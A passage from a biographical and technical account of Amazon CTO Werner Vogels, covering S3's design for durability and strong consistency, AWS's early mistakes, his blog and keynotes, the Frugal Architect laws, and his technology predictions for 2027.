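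S3 grew from eight internal services in 2006 to 262 in 2019. The first eight handled incoming requests, storage and retrieval, and included one that checked stored data for damage. Vogels argues that small services are easier to extend and verify. He says engineers can mathematically verify an algorithm of 2,000 lines but not one of 50,000. For the same reason, AWS replaced the standard encryption library's code for securing connections, which had about 70,000 lines, with about 5,000 lines that it could verify. S3 now uses the replacement for every transfer.

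The drawback is that no engineer can understand the whole system anymore, the way the first team could. To coordinate teams, Amazon relies on senior engineers who advise several of them, and on weekly meetings where teams present their operating results. Vogels admits that coordination is still a weakness, and that people sometimes find old documentation and write programs for an interface AWS meant to retire.

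The designers knew they would have to replace parts of S3 as it grew, but not how soon. At the meeting Vogels describes, Vermeulen wrote on the board how many objects he expected S3 to hold after six months. The group added two zeros to be safe, and S3 passed that number within two months. Growth also exposed mistakes. Later in 2006, according to Vermeulen, S3 copied objects so aggressively that it overloaded the network and took down Amazon's Japanese shop. AWS then got a separate network. By 2021 the service held more than 100 trillion objects. In his introduction to *In S3 simplicity is table stakes* (2025), a blog post by the S3 engineer Warfield, Vogels puts the number in the hundreds of trillions.

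### Protecting stored data

Vogels says that S3's first priority, ahead of even availability, is durability, which means not losing data. A customer can wait five minutes for a file but cannot replace one that has disappeared. S3 stores data across at least three zones, each made up of one or more data centers and typically kilometers from the others, so that the data can survive the destruction of a zone.

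Data can also become corrupted without any machine failing. Disks and memory occasionally turn a 0 into a 1, and Vogels learned at Amazon that even the internet's standard method for reliable transmission lets some errors through. S3 therefore computes a short number, called a checksum, from each object's contents. One of its services continually rereads stored objects and recomputes their checksums. If a new checksum differs from the original, the data has changed, and S3 repairs it from redundant data stored elsewhere.

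Vermeulen describes a kind of redundancy that takes less space than full copies and that AWS considers when it designs storage. In a simple version, a system splits a file into two halves and computes a third piece that records, bit by bit, where the halves differ. Any two of the three pieces are enough to rebuild the file. Stored on separate disks, the pieces take up one and a half times the file's size and protect against the loss of any one disk. Two full copies give the same protection but take up twice the file's size.

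Soon after launching S3, Amazon set a durability target of 99.999999999 percent a year, or eleven nines, Vogels recalls in *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon S3* (2021). At that level, the chance of losing a given object in a year is one in 100 billion, so a customer with ten million objects could expect to lose one every 10,000 years. Vogels estimates that a company with two copies in one data center gets four nines, which means 1,000 losses a year for the same ten million objects. Two data centers give five nines, or 100 losses a year.

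Eleven nines is a design target, and Amazon has not published a measured loss rate to compare with it. The target is an average, so it does not rule out one event that destroys many objects at once. With 100 trillion objects, S3 could meet the target and still lose an average of 1,000 a year.

### From eventual to strong consistency

For its first 14 years, S3 sometimes returned an old version of an object after a program had replaced it. Vogels explains why in *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021). S3 stores each object's details, such as its current version, separately from the object's contents. To answer quickly, it keeps copies of these details in a cache, a fast temporary store spread over many machines. The designers wanted requests to succeed even when part of the cache failed, so a write could go through one part of the cache and the next read through another part that still had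 the old details.

Vogels says S3 returned outdated data extremely rarely, and that this was acceptable for the website images and backups of 2006. It was a bigger problem for companies that later used S3 for data analysis. A program adding up a day's sales would get the wrong total if S3 gave it an old version of one file. Netflix, the software company Cloudera and others therefore built extra systems to detect outdated data, which their engineers had to maintain.

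Reading every record from permanent storage would have solved the problem but made S3 slower, so AWS kept the cache and added a component called a witness, which receives a notice whenever an object changes. Suppose a program replaces version 7 of a sales file with version 8, and the next read reaches a cache machine that still lists version 7. Before answering, the machine checks its record against the witness. Because the record is out of date, the machine discards it and fetches the new one from permanent storage. If the record were current, the machine could answer at once. This also required a reliable order for the changes to each object, which new software for replicating the records provided.

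The witness must always be available, since reads depend on it. It keeps only a little information about each object, in memory, so it responds quickly and AWS can replace a failed machine without copying much data. The engineers also had to be sure that no unusual sequence of reads and writes could return out-of-date data. At S3's scale, a one-in-a-billion event happens several times a day. They used mathematical proofs and model checking, in which a program systematically explores the possible sequences of events. Vogels says this took more work than writing the software.

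AWS introduced the change in 2020, according to notes on *Deep dive on Amazon S3*, a talk by two S3 engineers (Markle and Bornholt, 2025). All customers received it at no extra charge. Vogels writes that it did not make S3 slower or less available, though he gives no measurements. In 2008 he had left application developers to decide whether they could accept old values. With the new S3, they no longer have to make that decision, which supports Brooker's argument that large systems can now often provide strong consistency without the old penalties. Vogels again writes "we" throughout and does not name the engineers who designed the witness.

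### Mistakes Vogels admits

AWS at first treated accounts and identities as one concept, and separating them took a long time. Vogels told Killalea that he would never again combine them. An account determines who pays the bill, while an identity determines what a person or program may do. For example, a company may want one bill for fifty engineers but allow only two of them to delete its data.

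The second mistake was in S3's prices. At launch, customers paid 15 cents a month for each gigabyte they stored and 20 cents for each gigabyte they transferred, but nothing for each request. Some customers stored millions of tiny product pictures for eBay listings. If each picture was 10 kilobytes, a million downloads came to only 10 gigabytes, for which AWS earned $2, though its machines had to process a million requests. AWS later added a charge for requests. Vogels concluded that a company should charge for whatever drives its costs.

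He also says AWS underestimated how much its customers wanted human contact. It began as a self-service business that required only a credit card and an email address, and Vermeulen confirms that it launched with no salespeople. This suited the customer the founders had in mind, a student in a dorm room. But larger companies and many startups wanted account managers and advice on designing their systems.

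### How others describe his role

Vogels is "one of the forces behind Amazon's approach to cloud computing" in his official biography, and "proud to be involved with" AWS in a more personal text on the same page. These claims are modest for a CTO, and they fit the dated evidence. The journalist Nina Zipkin is similarly careful, writing in an Entrepreneur article that Fortune republished that he was "helping drive this effort" (Zipkin, 2015).

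Other publications go further. Technology Magazine (2024) calls him "a key architect" of AWS, which is defensible if it refers to his influence on S3 and on how AWS engineers think about failure, but not if it implies that he designed the first services. InformationWeek's *Amazon Cloud Turns 10* says AWS came from infrastructure that Vogels "was convinced he could sell as a service". That is wrong about AWS's origin, because Black, Pinkham and Jassy had all made the case for selling infrastructure before he joined. The magazine was more accurate in a 2008 article, which AWS quoted in *InformationWeek names Amazon CTO Werner Vogels Chief of the Year* (2009). The article gave Vogels "a key role" but added that AWS "isn't a one-man show", crediting Jassy with the business model and naming Charlie Bell as lead technical manager.

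Vogels is CTO of Amazon as a whole, but people often mistakenly call him the CTO of AWS, as TechRadar does, which makes him look like the head of engineering there. The confusion is understandable, since he mostly talks about AWS in public. He described himself to Seattle Business as an "external-facing technologist", whose work includes dealing with Amazon's partners, customers and the public.

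## Blog, keynotes, predictions and honors

Vogels's blog, All Things Distributed, is the oldest part of his public work. He wrote on an information page for conference organizers that one portrait of him appeared on the blog from 2005 to 2007, so the blog existed by the year he became CTO. The earliest posts in its archive date from about January 2006. One of them, "The Return & The Move", seems to mark a restart at a new address.

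### All Things Distributed

The blog's subtitle is "Werner Vogels on building scalable and robust distributed systems", but in its first years Vogels also wrote about his laptop, his favorite albums and the virtual world Second Life. When Jim Gray, the Microsoft researcher who had interviewed him in 2006, disappeared at sea in early 2007, Vogels posted repeatedly to recruit helpers for the search. Some of them looked through images on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

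As AWS grew, company news took up much of the blog. Vogels began dozens of post titles with "Expanding the Cloud", usually to announce a new service or a new group of data centers. Between 2012 and 2017 he also ran "Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading", a series of about forty posts recommending papers on subjects such as file systems, database locks and the epidemic methods he had worked on at Cornell.

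Colleagues now write some of the longest technical posts, and Vogels adds a short introduction. For example, Warfield's *DuckDB and the changing physics of analytics* (August 2026) explains the appeal of DuckDB, a database that runs inside the program that uses it instead of on separate servers. In the early 2000s, a single machine could not read very large data sets fast enough, so engineers divided them among many machines and combined the partial results. Reading a terabyte takes more than two hours over a network connection of one gigabit per second. At 100 gigabits per second it takes 80 seconds, and one machine may be enough. Dividing the work also has a drawback, because a complicated query often needs data from several parts at once.

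Vogels agrees in his introduction that much of this work no longer needs to leave the application. The post was also company news, since the team behind DuckDB was joining AWS. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) reports that by early December AWS was building DuckDB into its data analysis services, starting with Athena.

Vogels also presents Now Go Build, a video series in which he visits companies that use AWS, such as one that replants forests in Hawaii. A fellowship program for CTOs has the same name.

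### "Everything fails, all the time"

Vogels spoke at conferences before AWS held its own. INNOQ's *Notes from Werner Vogels's Keynote* (2008) records that at a talk in April 2008 he asked an audience made up almost entirely of Amazon customers to think of Amazon as a technology provider. He then described Amazon's move from one application and database to separate services, which he was still talking about in 2025. AWS held its first re:Invent, an annual conference in Las Vegas, in 2012, and Vogels gave a keynote there every year through 2025, fourteen in all.

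His best-known saying, "Everything fails, all the time", is a rule for designing large systems. If 2 percent of disks fail each year, a company with 100,000 disks loses five or six a day. Better disks would fail less often, but some would still fail, so engineers have to design systems so that customers never notice the failures.

One way to keep a service running when a server fails is to have a spare. Suppose two servers are each down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and either can do the work alone. If their failures are independent, customers lose service only 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if both servers depend on one power supply, a single fault can stop them together. For the same reason, S3 spreads its data over separate zones.

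In the 2025 keynote, which Chiang transcribed in *Think in Context*, Vogels described how the S3 team uses durability reviews to anticipate failures. An engineer who proposes a change that could endanger stored data first describes it in writing, lists every threat imaginable and works out safeguards. Vogels said this makes engineers "think in failure modes, not happy paths".

### The Frugal Architect

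Spare machines cost money, and in 2023 Vogels devoted much of his keynote to deciding when such spending is worthwhile. Controlling cost had been a main concern of the chief information officers he met, according to Amazon (2026). He called his advice "The Frugal Architect" and set it out as seven laws, which in summary are:

1. Treat cost as a design requirement from the start, like security.
2. Make a system's costs follow the way the business earns its money.
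3. Accept that every design trades cost against other goals, such as speed and resilience.
4. Measure what the system does, because nobody can manage costs they cannot see.
5. Build in controls that let the team reduce spending on less important parts.
6. Keep looking for small savings after the system is running.
7. Question habits that past success has made comfortable.

AWS had learned the second law from its early mistake in pricing S3.

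To use the controls in the fifth law, a team must know which parts of its system matter most. Vogels sorted Amazon's home page into three tiers. The first included search, browsing, the shopping cart, checkout and reviews, because the shop does not work without them. The second included recommendations and other personalized features, and the third included features that were nice to have. A technical team can then ask the business how much downtime it will accept in each tier. Vogels gave example availability targets of 99.99 percent for the first tier (about 53 minutes of downtime a year), 99.9 percent for the second (about 9 hours) and 99 percent for the third (about 88 hours).

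Suppose a small shop has three programs, one in each tier, and each costs $1,000 a month per data center. Running all three in three data centers costs $9,000 a month. Running checkout in three data centers, recommendations in two and a gift quiz in one costs $6,000. If the quiz's data center fails, customers go without the quiz until an engineer restarts it elsewhere, but the business knew this when it chose the cheaper arrangement.

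### The Renaissance Developer

Vogels gave his last re:Invent keynote on 4 December 2025. He said customers in every country he visited had been asking whether AI would take their jobs. He answered "Maybe", and expected AI to automate some tasks and make some skills obsolete. He then reframed the question as whether AI would make developers obsolete, and answered "Absolutely not", as long as they evolve.

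He argued mainly from history. Compilers freed most developers from writing instructions for a particular processor, and cloud services freed them from buying servers. Each time, developers learned the new tools and kept working. But compilers and rented servers left people to decide how a program should work, and AI can now make some of those decisions too, so these precedents support his forecast less than they seem to. The condition that developers evolve also makes the forecast hard to disprove, because he could say that any developer who lost a job had failed to evolve.

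He was more specific in an interview published the week before, *Amazon CTO's 2026 tech predictions include the dawn of the 'renaissance developer'* (Brady, 2025). He agreed that someone without deep technical knowledge could use AI to build a simple website in two hours instead of three weeks, if security was not a great concern, but he did not want his bank to work that way. He said a bank's developers need to be experts in both technology and finance, and they cannot tell a regulator that a mistake was the AI's.

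In the keynote, he compared the present to the Renaissance, when new tools and curiosity across many fields reinforced each other. His "Renaissance Developer" has five qualities: curiosity, systems thinking, clear communication, ownership and broad knowledge.

He used "curiosity" to mean a willingness to try things that may fail. He argued that developers learn more about a system from a failed build than from its documentation. Thinking in systems means expecting a change in one part to affect the others, often through feedback loops. For example, when a server is slow, programs that resend their requests add to its load and slow it further, which leads to more resending.

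Vogels said communication matters more with AI because developers now give machines instructions in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. He invited Clare Liguori, an engineer on AWS's coding tool Kiro, to describe a remedy. Before writing code, Kiro drafts requirements, a design and a list of tasks, which the developer can correct. When her team wanted Kiro to notify users that it needed their attention, the first design was far more complicated than they expected, so they changed the plan before any code was written. Liguori estimated that this feature took about half the time it would have taken if they had simply prompted an AI for code.

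He used "ownership" to mean responsibility for the quality of the software, even when AI writes it. Developers understand code as they write it, but when AI writes the code, they have to review it afterward to understand it. He called the backlog of these reviews "verification debt". Software may reach customers before anyone has checked what it does, and AI models sometimes invent features that don't exist. His remedies included automated tests and more code reviews between people, which also let senior engineers pass on their judgment to junior ones.

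Vogels argued that good intentions are not enough for this, and told a story about Jeff Bezos listening in on customer service calls. An agent knew that a customer wanted to return a table before she spoke, because customers had returned 70 percent of those tables due to poor packaging. Everyone involved already wanted to prevent the returns, but nothing changed until Amazon gave agents a button that took a faulty product off sale and alerted the people responsible for it. Vogels sees code review as the same kind of mechanism.

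Vogels's model for wide knowledge was Jim Gray, whom he called his mentor. Gray was a database expert who once walked into a server room and concluded from the rattling of the disks that the database had a bad layout. He also understood business and worked with astronomers on a survey of the sky. Vogels recommends having depth in one subject and familiarity with many, as Gray did.

### After the last keynote

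Vogels told the audience that ending his keynote series was his own decision and that he was not leaving Amazon. He said that after fourteen conferences they deserved "young, fresh, new voices", and that Amazon had many engineers with stories to tell. He was still Amazon's CTO in November 2026. InfoQ's *Durable Functions and Werner Vogels' Last Keynote* called his talk the highlight of the conference for most practitioners and his departure from the stage the main subject of discussion afterward.

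AWS replaced Vogels with several speakers. Meetup's *re:Invent keynote watch party* notes that AWS had advertised his last talk as "the definitive developer keynote of 2025". In the 2026 program, the developer keynote, on Monday 30 November, went to Marc Brooker, the database engineer who had criticized the Dynamo paper, and three colleagues, listed in AWS's *Keynotes* as Eric Johnson, Martin Beeby and Neha Rungta. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, had the Thursday keynote, about the infrastructure beneath its services. Swaminathan Sivasubramanian, Vogels's co-author on Dynamo, led a keynote on data and AI. Vogels was not a speaker at any of the five keynotes.

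### Technology predictions

Every year since the end of 2020, Vogels has published predictions for the coming year "and beyond". His list for 2027, which Amazon summarized on 24 November 2026, has five predictions.

Vogels predicts that neuroscience will influence computer design. In an ordinary computer, moving data between memory and processor uses energy and produces heat. The brain stores and processes information in the same place and needs about as much power as a small light bulb. Some chip designers are copying this arrangement, while Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, grows human neurons on chips, where they learn tasks by trial and error.

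The second prediction is about security. Experts used to need weeks to find a flaw in software and turn it into an attack, which gave defenders time to fix it. AI agents now do this quickly and cheaply enough that an attacker can run hundreds of them at once. Vogels expects organizations to respond by having their own agents attack new software hundreds or thousands of times before release, and keep attacking it for as long as it runs.

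He also expects engineers to design for sovereignty, meaning control over where data is, who holds the encryption keys and which AI model may use the data. An agent can now copy a database to another country or switch models within minutes, so a system that is compliant in the morning may no longer be by the afternoon. Vogels wants compliance to be proven every time someone deploys a change. But he warns against overreacting, because isolating a system does not by itself give its owner control.

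In medicine, he foresees scientists using AI agents to search the evidence and develop treatments for individual patients. His fifth prediction is that non-surgical brain interfaces, which would pick up signals from outside the skull and turn them into actions, will become an everyday technology by about 2030.

In *Predictions 2027 and beyond*, Vellante (2026) writes that security and sovereignty already shape the decisions of large companies, while living neural systems and everyday brain interfaces are much further off. Vogels told him that people may come to value human work as they value organic food, so that "human becomes sort of the new organic".

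Vogels calls himself a techno-optimist, but he acknowledges that people can use technology maliciously and says organizations should prepare for this. He had also warned Brady that makers of companion robots for lonely or sick people could use the robots to recommend products. He considered this a big risk because users trust such devices so much. He was less worried that people would prefer machines to human company.

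He also has a commercial interest in many of these subjects, as Brady points out. His 2026 list included companion devices, and in the interview he praised Amazon's home robot Astro and its voice assistant Alexa. For 2022 he predicted an "everywhere cloud" extending to connected devices, for which AWS sells software. Two predictions on the latest list also correspond to AWS products. The one about continuous attacks matches AWS Continuum, which finds risks in customers' code and proves which ones attackers could exploit, and the one about sovereignty matches the AWS European Sovereign Cloud. Vellante considers these two the most immediate. Vogels may be promoting what Amazon sells, but Amazon also builds products for problems its customers report to him, so the overlap alone does not discredit a prediction.

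Many of the older predictions are too vague to check. "The workforce of tomorrow is mission-driven", from the list for 2025, gives no number or date. Vogels's prediction for 2024 that AI assistants would change developers' productivity is easier to compare with events. The assistants did change it, and by his last keynote he was telling developers that they would write less code and review more. But the prediction was fairly safe, since he had already published a post about AI coding companions in 2023, when Amazon was selling one.

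The other is "Quantum-safe becomes the only safe", from the 2026 list. Vogels told Brady that criminals were collecting encrypted data now to read it with quantum computers in four or five years. He said this applied to everything people encrypt today, which is too broad. Quantum computers mainly threaten the methods that two parties use to agree on a secret key or sign a message, while strong encryption with a key they already share should remain secure. But much internet traffic depends on the vulnerable methods, so the danger he described is real. In early December 2026, Hof reported in *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers* (2026) that the US government and major technology companies were calling for a faster move to encryption that resists quantum computers. Vogels was right that encryption is moving in this direction, but the replacement is far from complete, and the date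 he gave for the first decryptions is still three or four years away.

### Honors

Most of Vogels's honors came from the technology press between 2008 and 2012, when cloud computing was new to many businesses. InformationWeek's editors named him their 2008 Chief of the Year for explaining and promoting the cloud.

Vogels was Media Momentum's Personality of the Year in 2009, and in 2010 readers of the technology site ReadWriteWeb voted him the most influential executive in cloud computing by a double-digit margin. TechTarget included him among its ten cloud computing leaders in 2010, 2011 and 2012, and he topped a similar list in Wired in 2012. These lists reflect his visibility more than his technical work.

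The Dutch embassy in Washington gave Vogels its Holland on the Hill award in 2014. Since 2017, he has been an executive member of the International Academy of Digital Arts and Sciences, which presents the Webby Awards for websites and other online work.

The 2019 SIGMOD Systems Award, a research prize for influential database systems, honored Aurora, a relational database that AWS designed for the cloud. Vogels's blog post announcing the award describes it as going to the "Amazon Aurora development team" and gives no reason to count it among his personal honors.
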